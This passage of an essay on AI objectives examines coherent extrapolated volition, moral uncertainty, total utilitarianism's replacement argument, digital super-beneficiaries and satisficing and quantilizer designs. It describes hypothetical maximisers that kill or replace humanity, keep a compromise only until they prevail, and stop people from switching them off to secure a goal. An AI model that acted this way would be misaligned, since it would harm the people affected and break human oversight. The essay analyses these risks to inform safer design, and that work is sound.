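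Yudkowsky gives three reasons for caution about an extrapolated wish. It may be hard to predict (spread), contradict itself (muddle) or be difficult to explain to the person today (distance). Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of wishes as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated people to prevent something than to demand it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, the system has good reason not to destroy any but little reason to fill our lives with it. Before finishing the document, he made these rules optional because they might make it too hard for people to replace a bad first design.

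Leaving contested matters alone works for choices like pizza, but it is much harder when doing nothing also favours one side. Forethought notes that some environmentalists and people concerned above all with suffering might want most of the universe to remain a nature reserve, while others would see that as a huge waste.

In such cases the system needs a rule for compromise. One candidate is Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each party has limited influence and can save it for the decisions it cares about most. A few people who care strongly about animals could then protect them, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them. But bargaining needs a starting point, which settles what happens if talks fail. Thomas Cederborg objected to starting from a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create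 hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to the other 99 percent. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would let the 1 percent use all the resources in return for a promise not to harm anyone. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who could miss this problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

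He also worried that most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. If 80 percent did not care what happened to artificial minds, they could vote to let anyone create such minds and torture them. Arbital describes a possible remedy in which the project's contributors are extrapolated separately and can approve or reject the result but not edit it. If they reject it, the system repeats the process without the parts of people's wills that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. This would prevent some terrible outcomes, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

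### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive when the system starts. If these people would want on reflection to include chimpanzees or the dead, they can do so later, whereas the designers might regret including wasps from the start. He gives a similar reason for combining people's wishes instead of granting each person's separately. People can decide through a collective process to give everyone an individual domain, but if they start with separate domains, they have no way to redesign the rules that connect them. He also fears that extrapolating a six-month-old baby in isolation could produce a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult, because it is the parents, not the baby, who expect the baby to grow up.

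The argument that people can correct the membership later works only if the first members would want to correct it. An excluded group depends on the goodwill of those included, just as artificial minds do in the example of the selfish majority.

Arbital also argues that all living people are an obvious group to agree on, which should discourage anyone from fighting over the system. A commenter on the page disagrees. One person might want to weight people by their current influence, another to include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children to include future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter grants that enormous wealth could satisfy everyone who just wants a happy life, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and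 their wishes compete for the same resources. This is a good objection to the claim that equal weights would prevent conflict, though equal weights could still be the fairest choice.

A single person's values might also have no coherent extrapolation. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, suggests that we want a future with something left to strive for. But that future would be better if we already had what we were striving for, so we should prefer a second future that includes it, then a third, and so on until nothing is left to want. A commenter sensibly replied that we could value the whole sequence of choosing a goal, meeting obstacles and overcoming them. It is harder to answer Häggström's more general worry that some conflicts between our values might disappear only if we gave up something central.

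### Doing what is right or what is permissible

Designers could ask the system to find out what is morally right and do it, instead of asking what people would want. Bostrom calls this moral rightness. It avoids having to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, and it could correct moral errors that everybody shares, but it works only if there are moral facts for the system to find.

If no moral facts exist, the objective gives every outcome the same score and a maximiser has no reason to prefer one to another. Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) suggests telling the system to shut itself down in that case or do something else that people have judged harmless. The designers would need to decide how sure the system must be that there are no moral facts before it does this. Suppose it assigns a 1 percent probability to moral facts existing. The possibility that they don't exist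 adds the same amount to every plan's score, so a maximiser would choose as if they certainly did. The fallback therefore has to be a separate rule that takes effect when the probability of moral facts drops below some level.

If moral facts do exist, the result may be terrible for us. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, for example, the system would have to make hedonium. Under Bostrom's more modest alternative, moral permissibility, the system considers only actions that are not morally wrong and, among these, does what humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. He includes an instruction to shut down in a controlled way if there are no moral facts or if the main instruction turns out to have no clear meaning.

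Permissibility is less demanding than moral rightness because many moral theories allow people to do less than the best. Suppose that filling the galaxy with hedonium would be worth 100 morally and a flourishing human civilisation 40, and that people much prefer the civilisation. A system told to do what is morally right would have to choose hedonium, but one told to do what is permissible could choose the civilisation if permissibility requires only that nobody is wronged. The second system also has an easier task, since it has to recognise wrong actions but doesn't have to rank the others.

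However, hedonistic utilitarianism in its usual form treats every action except the best as wrong. If that theory is true, a system limited to permissible actions would also produce hedonium, so the proposal protects people only if the true morality leaves them some freedom. The proposal also has all the difficulties of CEV, because the system still has to use CEV to choose among the permissible actions.

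Katja Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, doubts that a separate appeal to morality is worth making. If people care about objective morality, a system that follows their extrapolated wishes will investigate it. Telling the system to do what is morally right would make a difference mainly if people, even after careful reflection, would not want to do what is right, or would want to only up to a point. The designers would then be imposing a morality that nobody would choose to follow fully.

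### Dividing belief among moral theories

A system that cannot discover which moral theory is true could give each theory a probability and choose the action with the highest average value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this with three utilitarian views, each with a probability of one third. The first sets no limit on value, the second limits how good or bad the world can be, and the third limits only how good it can be.

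| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Limits on good and bad | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Limit on good only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

The average value of the common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53. A gamble with equal chances of the best feasible future and extinction is worth 0.5, so the system would choose the utopia over the gamble.

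But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views, which the views don't imply. Each view determines only how outcomes compare on its own scale, and the unit of that scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose instead that the difference between the worst and best feasible futures is equally important on every view. This divides the numbers for the first two views by 2 and those for the third by 10,001. The average falls to about 0.13 for the utopia and about 0.17 for the gamble, so the system now prefers the gamble, even though its probabilities and each view's ranking of the two options are unchanged. The third view still favours the utopia, but terrible futures take up almost all of its scale, so it has little influence on a choice that does not involve them.

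The choice of scale matters even more when a terrible future is possible. Forethought compares these two options:

| Option | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Risky | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the first scale, the safe option averages 0.53 and the risky one about −333. On the second, the safe option averages 0.14 and the risky one 0.17. On the first scale, the third view would still determine the choice if the system gave it a probability of only one in 5,000 and divided the rest equally between the other two.

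Forethought rejects both scales because they depend on how much of the universe we could affect. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that we could affect over a billion times more than people had thought. On the first scale, this discovery would have cut the unlimited view's weight in choices about outcomes of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Forethought finds two other methods more plausible. One gives each view the same variance across possible outcomes, and slightly favours the safe option. The other connects the scales of pairs of views through something they seem to agree about, such as how bad suffering is, and strongly favours the risky option.

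A system unsure which method is right could also average over the methods, but it would need a common scale for comparing their results. A parliament of theories avoids the need for that scale, but bargaining between theories, like bargaining between people, needs a starting position.

### What the system cannot work out for itself

People often hope that a superintelligence could solve these problems for us. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement. He suggests choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the system to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The system would know a lot about them and could not manipulate them. This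 is a sensible way to prohibit obvious crimes, but it gives less guidance about digital minds or distant galaxies, which few admirable people of the past considered.

Alexander Kruel, whom Grace quotes, argues that a system has to work as its designers intended in a great many ways before it can outsmart humanity. He thinks it very unlikely that designers would get all of that right and fail only on the system's final goal, just as engineers would hardly build an autopilot that never crashes but keeps flying to the wrong city. Grace doubts the comparison. One of her readers suggests it might fail because investors will pay for planes that fly to all sorts of destinations, but not for ones that crash. Developers therefore have strong evidence about whether a system is capable and much weaker evidence about whether its final goal is right.

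The hope is most reasonable for questions of fact. A superintelligence would be better than any person at finding Fred's diamond or predicting how he would respond to an argument. But it would need some standard to tell which predicted responses should count. Arbital warns that some stimuli, such as certain rotating spirals, might change people's minds by effectively hacking their brains. Another of Grace's readers points out that a system free to ask what people would agree to under torture or brain surgery could justify any goal. Almost everyone would exclude torture, but it is much harder to say whether ten years among brilliant and charming philosophers would improve someone's values or merely replace them.

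An idealised self might also give bad advice. A reader of Arbital describes an objection by the philosopher David Sobel, in which a perfected version of a person finds the original's life hopelessly inferior and recommends death. The reader proposes giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time, so that it would see the original as misinformed rather than beyond help. This repair seems to work, but it does so because somebody today judged the advice unacceptable.

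In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that has learned and grown for so long that it has become a vast and alien mind, and asks why its attitudes should determine what he ought to value. A person can be idealised in many ways, and these might lead to different conclusions. Asking an idealised self which way is correct does not help if each one recommends the process that produced it. Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have to decide what to value, though idealised selves could still be useful advisers.

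Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He intends CEV as only a first step, which extrapolated humanity can then replace with something better. But he admits that different first steps might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which one we reach as long as it is a nice place to live. This attitude is easier to defend if the aim is an acceptable outcome rather than a near-best one, since many different futures could be acceptable. But it still depends on all the likely end points being good enough, which nobody has shown.

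Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to check the predicted outcome before the system acts. The judge would be a tolerant person who could only approve or reject the outcome, so they couldn't rewrite the future to suit their own taste. However, Yudkowsky thinks something about even a very good future is bound to horrify people today, as much of modern life would have horrified an American in 1800. A judge from that year might have rejected the present because of interracial marriage. But without a judge, nobody would notice if the extrapolation had gone wrong.

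## Whether the best outcome by a correct standard would be acceptable

A judge who rejected a superintelligence's proposed future might have caught a mistake or failed to recognise something good. To rule out mistakes, suppose that the system's objective is true value, with every good correctly weighted, and that the system measures every outcome without error. None of the failures described so far could then occur. People today might still reject the result, and on some leading theories of value the best outcome would contain no people.

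### Replacing everyone with happier beings

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, with negative well-being subtracted. The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected it partly because of the replacement argument. According to this argument, a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy new people take their place.

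*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) describes two cases in which total utilitarianism requires killing everyone and replacing them. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all sentient beings on Earth and replace them with others, such as brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be greater, possibly only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims already live in a world without suffering, but their replacements would have slightly more total well-being. If the present population and its descendants would enjoy 1,000 units of well-being and the replacements 1,001, a maximiser of total well-being would kill everyone to gain one unit. Total utilitarianism ranks that outcome highest, so this is not a case of perverse instantiation.

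Knutsson argues that total utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable as negative utilitarianism to the objection that it recommends destroying the world. Philosophers usually direct this objection at negative utilitarianism, as R. N. Smart did, and many of them prefer total utilitarianism. Defenders of total utilitarianism could say that it recommends killing everyone in fewer situations, but Knutsson replies that nobody has explained how to count situations. He expects the same objection to apply to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, and to a mixed theory that also values beauty, since someone might be able to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one.

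Knutsson considers three replies that utilitarians could make. One is that replacement would not be so terrible. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about improved humans, and then AIs, taking our place until every light in the night sky is a blissful robot, though he may have a gradual and peaceful succession in mind. Knutsson answers that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when someone puts down a badly injured animal, and that extra happiness does not seem enough to justify killing. He also believes that positive well-being does not exist, which helps explain why he gives extra happiness so little weight. But many people who disagree with him about happiness would share his judgement about the killing.

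Another reply is that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best option in practice, because the attempt might fail and because it is usually better to cooperate with people who have other values. This is a good reply for humans but a much weaker one for a superintelligence, which might face no serious opposition. Knutsson mentions that an AI with roughly utilitarian values might kill people to use them as raw material, or to stop them from interfering with its plans. He thinks a careful, peaceful approach to building such an AI would plausibly be best even by utilitarian standards, since a failure could mean losing vast amounts of well-being. That reason mostly stops applying once the AI is firmly in control.

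The remaining reply is that people produce better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating. Knutsson points out that this does not change which acts are right under the theory. The reply also gives no protection from a maximiser, which calculates by definition.

Knutsson defended his argument in *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?*, a forum discussion. One commenter, who said he was not a utilitarian, objected that refusing to leave existing beings even one galaxy out of billions would be "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident". He argued that utilitarians would do better to bind themselves to cooperate. Knutsson asked about a dictator so powerful that nobody else's wishes mattered. The commenter suggested that even this dictator might be living in a simulation designed to test him, but accepted that the scenario could exclude such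 possibilities and that the dictator would then commit atrocities. He concluded that everyone else has good reason to stop such a dictator from gaining power. This is also a reason not to build a maximiser of total well-being, but it gives us no reason to expect that one would spare us.

Another commenter imagined that almost everyone had become a utilitarian and chose to make way for happier beings. He found this much less repugnant, which suggests that people object mainly to the killing and less to the resulting population. An objective could reflect this by counting each unwilling death as very bad. If one such death counted as much as a million happy lives, the system would keep a person alive whenever this took fewer resources than a million replacements would. But it would use as few resources as possible to do so, and would take everything else the person had.

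### Minds that need fewer resources

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why happier replacements may well be possible. They define a super-beneficiary as a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than the victims lose. Nozick thought the monster was an embarrassment for utilitarianism, because the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster.

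Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, if they are conscious or matter morally for some other reason. Owners of suitable hardware could copy a mind almost instantly. Digital minds would not need food or housing, so the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten of them for a year. They could think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one. They could also enjoy things without getting bored.

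Their pleasures might even be more intense than any of ours. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. Engineers designing a mind would be free to make its best moments as good as the worst torture is bad.

The conclusion does not depend on hedonism. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build minds whose only desire, to live in a universe with at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied. If it consists in goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, digital minds could have more of those than humans do. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates individuals who benefit more than any human with large populations that outweigh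 humans only collectively. The difference matters to anyone who doubts that many small claims can together outweigh a large one, but not to a maximiser of total well-being, which sums well-being across all individuals.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries once such beings exist, and to die out if humans are no longer useful. More ordinary principles also cause problems for humans. If a government paid every mind the same basic income, and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If every mind had a vote, humans would soon be a tiny minority.

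They propose a compromise that gives 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might consider it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because the digital economy would be so much richer than ours. If the resources were the 20 billion galaxies that Forethought thinks we could affect, humans would get two million of them.

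This is an excellent bargain for anyone who is unsure which side is right or wants to avoid a fight. A maximiser that is certain of its objective would accept it only to avoid a fight. Suppose that such a system has a 95 percent chance of prevailing if it claims everything, and a 96 percent chance if it guarantees humans their share. Claiming everything has an expected value of 0.95, while the compromise has one of 0.96 × 0.9999, or about 0.96, so the system offers the compromise. Once it has prevailed, however, it does better by breaking the bargain, because its outcome is then worth 1 instead of 0.9999.

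Shulman and Bostrom therefore think a future in which both groups flourish is easier to describe than a stable arrangement that prevents one from later trampling the other. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, and discuss whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent to it. This might work against a society of many digital minds, but it would not restrain a single maximiser more powerful than all of them.

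### Whether the theory or the reaction is wrong

Nozick treated our horror at the utility monster as evidence against the theory. That seems reasonable, because moral theories get much of their support from our judgements about cases, and few judgements are firmer than the one against killing everybody. Someone who agrees could adopt a theory on which we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people, so replacement would achieve nothing. But Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version of this theory gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, an implication most people would also reject.

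The theory could also be right about which outcome is best without settling whether anyone may bring it about. Forethought allows for this when it says that a moral view can rank every outcome without always recommending the best one. On such a view, a world of blissful machines might be better than ours, but it would still be wrong to kill us to create it. A maximiser would kill us anyway if that led to the highest score. The mistake would then be building a system to maximise value, even though the theory of value was correct.

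Alternatively, our reaction might be mistaken. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used claims of special privilege to justify oppressing other groups and abusing animals. If two minds have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, it is hard to see why one should matter less because it runs on silicon.

Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Eutopia is Scary* argues that even a very good future would horrify us, and that this is a general reason to distrust our reactions. If Benjamin Franklin were brought to the early twenty-first century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. When Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world that would offend his own beliefs, he came up with one in which people hide scientific knowledge so that others can enjoy discovering it, and he grew increasingly attracted to it.

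He also warns against treating shock as a sign of quality, since most possible changes make things worse and very little discomfort comes from improvement. So horror at a proposed future is some evidence against it, though weaker than it seems.

Even mild utopias put people off. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports that he surveyed several hundred people about various utopias, and none received an average rating as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks such descriptions tend to sound dull because they leave out conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to portray many ways of life at once, and alien because they lack many familiar things. In the novel *Walden Two*, people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Karnofsky thinks each detail would improve most people's lives, yet when he imagines the community, he pictures fake smiles and a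 vague pressure not to complain.

The utopia that scored best in Karnofsky's survey let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with others, and made everyone rich enough to afford it. The common-sense utopia described earlier closely resembles it, and so is a fair example of what people would accept, even if a short description leaves them lukewarm. His follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, arranges possible utopias from conservative, which change only a few specific things, to radical, which sound more perfect but also scarier. A maximiser would have no reason to prefer the conservative ones.

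An outcome may seem dull only because of how it is described, and its strangeness would probably wear off for people who lived in the new world, as it might have for Franklin. Neither explanation accounts for why people object to being replaced. They would be dead, however familiar or exciting their successors' lives were. Perhaps this objection is mere self-interest, as a utilitarian could say, but an acceptable outcome is one that informed people today would judge good, and they are entitled to count their own deaths against it. The best outcome could therefore be unacceptable even if nobody had made a moral mistake.

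### Value as a product of many factors

Suppose the system leaves everybody alive, free and happy. *No Easy Eutopia*, written by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, argues that such a future could still fall far short of the best. It begins with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, such as how society treats digital minds, how many people exist, and how varied their lives are. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

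Each factor has an expected value of 0.5, and the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values, so a future with N factors has an expected value of 2⁻ᴺ. That is about 0.03 with five factors, 0.001 with ten and one in a million with twenty. One bad factor can remove most of a future's value. A future with four perfect factors and a fifth at 0.05 is worth only 0.05, although its factors average 0.81, while a future that scores 0.81 on all five is worth about 0.35.

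In the model with five factors, a future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64. Roughly 1 future in 160 is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, and about 1 in 3,800 is near-best.

The product form fits some cases well. Forethought compares it to a person who has good health, money and friends but severe depression, and whose life may be closer to an average one than to the best. But the factors are probably not independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other moral questions better too, which would make very good futures more common than the model implies.

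The model also cannot represent futures worse than nothing, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number. When a reader raised this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely or worth ignoring.

Low odds of reaching the best future by chance are not an obstacle for a maximiser with the right objective. Forethought defines a narrow target in terms of futures where people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome, whereas the maximiser would raise every factor as far as it could. The important question here is how much it would lose, by its own standard, by stopping at a future that people would accept.

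### Value that grows with resources

Forethought thinks that if value is linear in resources, a future must use most of the resources we can reach, and use them in almost exactly the right way, to achieve even half of the possible value.

Forethought estimates that about 10²² stars are within reach. A utopia around one star would therefore achieve about 10⁻²² of the value of using every star the same way. An ideal society spread over the whole Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion.

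The second condition follows if the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all the others. Forethought points out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have fat-tailed distributions of this kind, and that experiences may too. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the second. This is rather weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but the argument does not depend heavily on it. As with hedonium, the best future repeats the arrangement of matter that produces value most efficiently as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. Unless many other arrangements are nearly as efficient, almost any other future loses most of the value.

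Such a future could still be wonderful to live in. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse gave the example of a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value, whose joy, freedom and discoveries might far exceed everything good that has happened so far.

A maximiser of a linear good would still reject that future, since it could do 100,000 times better. It would also have little reason to make an exception for us. If it left the Sun to people and used every other star for the best arrangement, it would lose only about one part in 10²² of the good it could achieve. Most agents would consider that negligible, but a maximiser counts every loss, however small. It would spare the solar system only if its objective valued doing so for its own sake, or if taking it would, or might, reduce the good it achieved elsewhere.

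### Value with an upper limit

If value has an upper limit, a wonderful future around one star might already be close to it, but Forethought argues that most views with such a limit are just as demanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations, everything we could do would make only a tiny difference to the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so value would be nearly linear in our resources.

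The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Forethought sees a technical problem with such views, because they can prefer one option even when another gives a better chance of reaching every level of overall goodness. Setting that aside, the result depends on whether the limit applies to goods and bads separately or only after subtracting the bads from the goods.

Suppose, for illustration, that x star systems' worth of goods has a value of x / (1 + x), which can never exceed 1, and that x star systems' worth of bads has a value of −x / (1 + x). A utopia around one star would then have a value of 0.5, halfway to the limit.

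| Future | Goods and bads limited separately | Limit applied after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| One good star system | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² good star systems | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but one system is bad | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, but nine systems are bad | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same, but one part in a thousand is bad | 0 | 1 |
| 32 star systems, one part in a thousand bad | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Half of 10²² systems good, half bad, plus one good system | 0 | 0.5 |

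In the middle column, one bad star system among 10²² cancels half the combined value of all the others. This is the basis of Forethought's claim that bads amounting to one part in 10²² can prevent a future from having most of the possible value. The loss is even greater if bads can outweigh goods without limit.

However, the claim concerns civilisations that spread everywhere. On the same curve, a civilisation that tolerated bads at one part in a thousand could still reach a near-best value of 0.94 if it stopped at about 32 star systems. Spreading further would add almost nothing to the goods, while the bads would keep growing. A maximiser could do better only by removing the remaining bads. Many of these would probably be the quarrels, failures and disappointments of free people, and Karnofsky thinks we get much of life's meaning from challenges and conflict. Removing every bad could require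 more control than people would accept.

The right-hand column shows the exception, where the limit applies after subtraction. If that limit is low enough, a wide range of futures come close to the best, and a maximiser that had given people a good future would gain little from changing it. Forethought finds this view rather implausible, partly because of the last row, where half the universe is terrible, yet one extra good system moves the whole future from being as bad as extinction to halfway to the best.

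Such a view may also favour extinction if there is no limit, or only a very distant one, to how bad a future can be. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst cancels a near-certainty of the best. A maximiser that could not reduce the risk below that level would prefer a universe with nobody in it. The view most tolerant of imperfect futures could therefore lead to the same result as negative utilitarianism.

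### Trade and compromise

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay by the same two authors, considers whether people might reach a very good future even though few futures qualify. It argues that most people are unlikely to come to share the correct moral view and act on it. If objective moral truths exist, they may seem so alien that people would not want to follow them, or even to learn them. If there are none, reflection leaves too many moral questions unsettled for people to agree, and even two classical utilitarians could end up wanting different futures, as in Carlsmith's example.

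They have more hope for trade between people with different values. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy we can reach. The majority would get nearly everything they want, and the minority would lose only one part in 20 billion. Superintelligent advisers could help find such deals and might make unbreakable contracts possible.

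This works because the majority's wishes take few resources to satisfy. Two groups whose values are both linear have much less to gain from trade, since each wants all the matter for its own purpose. They can help each other only through what Forethought calls a hybrid good, such as a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Similar values can even reduce the gains from trade. Two people who care about worship but believe in different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

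Threats are a more serious danger. Somebody who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from somebody who does. On views that give heavy weight to bads, the harm from carrying out even a small proportion of such threats could outweigh everything else. By the figures in the table, one star system's worth of carried-out threats would destroy half the value of the reachable universe.

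The arguments still made MacAskill more optimistic. He once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10 percent after encountering some of the arguments, and settled on 5 to 10 percent after analysing them further.

Trade requires more than one party with something to offer, and Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles. A superintelligence that controlled everything would have nothing to gain by trading with people who controlled nothing. People would therefore have to agree on the division beforehand and build it into the objective, for example by making a flourishing human civilisation one of its goods, with diminishing returns. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for four goods, a weight of one in ten thousand would give that civilisation exactly the share that Shulman and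 Bostrom propose. Nearly everyone would consider this a great improvement, though a convinced total utilitarian would consider the objective slightly wrong.

### Tiny chances of vast value

*No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching the best future to sailing to a small and distant island. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the island is small but preferred to improve the ship, so that society reliably moves towards better futures even if it never reaches the best one. He asked why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss, and whether the reason was simply that the prize is so large.

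Forethought describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is linear in resources, the utopia, which uses one of 10²² stars, is worth about 10⁻²² of the best possible future. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9 of the best, so the gamble is worth at least 0.9 × 0.00001, or 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is almost 10¹⁷ times as much as the utopia. A system that maximises a linear good would therefore give up a certain utopia for a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. Philosophers call this kind of preference fanatical, and Forethought mentions it as one motive for thinking that value has a limit.

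Fanaticism is hard to avoid without giving up something else. Suppose you are certain to get an outcome worth 1, and somebody offers to multiply its value by ten if you accept a 0.1 percent reduction in your current chance of getting it. This looks like a good deal, and so does the same offer each time it is repeated. After 10,000 such deals, you have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting an outcome worth 10 to the power of 10,000, and otherwise you get nothing.

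Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes right to pass up an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

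A maximiser of unbounded value is reckless. If it could use only 10²² stars, the best feasible future would be finite, which would limit the risks it took. But a superintelligence could not be certain that its physics was complete. Suppose it gave a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to some way of reaching 10⁶⁰ stars, and that trying would use up everything it had. The attempt would have an expected value of 10³⁰ stars, 100 million times the value of the 10²² it could otherwise use. It would therefore make the attempt, and would almost certainly leave a universe with nothing of value in it.

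If there were no limit to what the system could achieve, there might be no best plan to choose. For example, if its resources doubled every year until it spent them on something good, any plan to spend them in a particular year would be worse than a plan to spend them a year later, but a system that waited for ever would produce nothing. The definition of a maximiser does not cover cases where no plan has the highest expected score.

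An upper limit on value solves both problems on the positive side. If nothing can be worth more than 1, a 10⁻³⁰ chance can add at most 10⁻³⁰ to the expected value, and waiting soon stops being worth the risk. But the limit also makes the system timid. On the curve in the table, a civilisation with a million good star systems and no bads is worth 0.999999, so the system would refuse a gamble with a 1 in 500,000 chance of losing everything, even to gain all 10²² stars. Total utilitarians would think that absurdly cautious. People who only want an acceptable outcome have much less reason to mind, since a million good star systems is already far more than they hoped for.

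## Maximising less than fully

Designers could change how the system uses its scores, rather than changing the objective by putting an upper limit on value. If the system did not have to pick the highest-scoring plan, the first premise of the pessimistic argument would be false, and one badly overrated plan would not necessarily determine the future.

### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing, in which an agent aims for an aspiration level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that a maximiser aims for the single best option, whereas a satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it has reached that range. In the simplest version, the system accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, like a house-hunter who buys the first house that is good enough.

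This rule excludes plans that score too low, but none that score too high. In the railway example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 would accept sending both trains straight on, which the proxy scores at 0.9, but would also accept the crash, which scores 1.0. If the designers raised the threshold to 0.95 in the hope of a better result, only the crash would pass. The rule also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the system picks. A search that starts with ordinary plans might be quite safe, but the safety would come from the order of the search rather than from the rule.

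A system with a modest target can also end up maximising. Suppose a system has to make ten paperclips and picks the plan most likely to succeed. It can always raise the probability a little by counting the paperclips again, guarding the factory or preventing people from switching it off. The designers could tell it to accept any plan with a 99 percent chance of success, but building a paperclip maximiser would meet that condition too.

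If the target is out of reach, the system may never stop searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that exploration does not settle when the aspiration level is too high. This matters for a broad objective because nobody knows in advance how good a world the system could achieve.

### Sampling from trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from the better actions in a set that people trust.

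1. The designers choose a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. It might describe what a competent person would do in the same position.
2. The system ranks the actions by their scores on its objective.
3. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

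If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities. When q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only actions with non-zero base probability.

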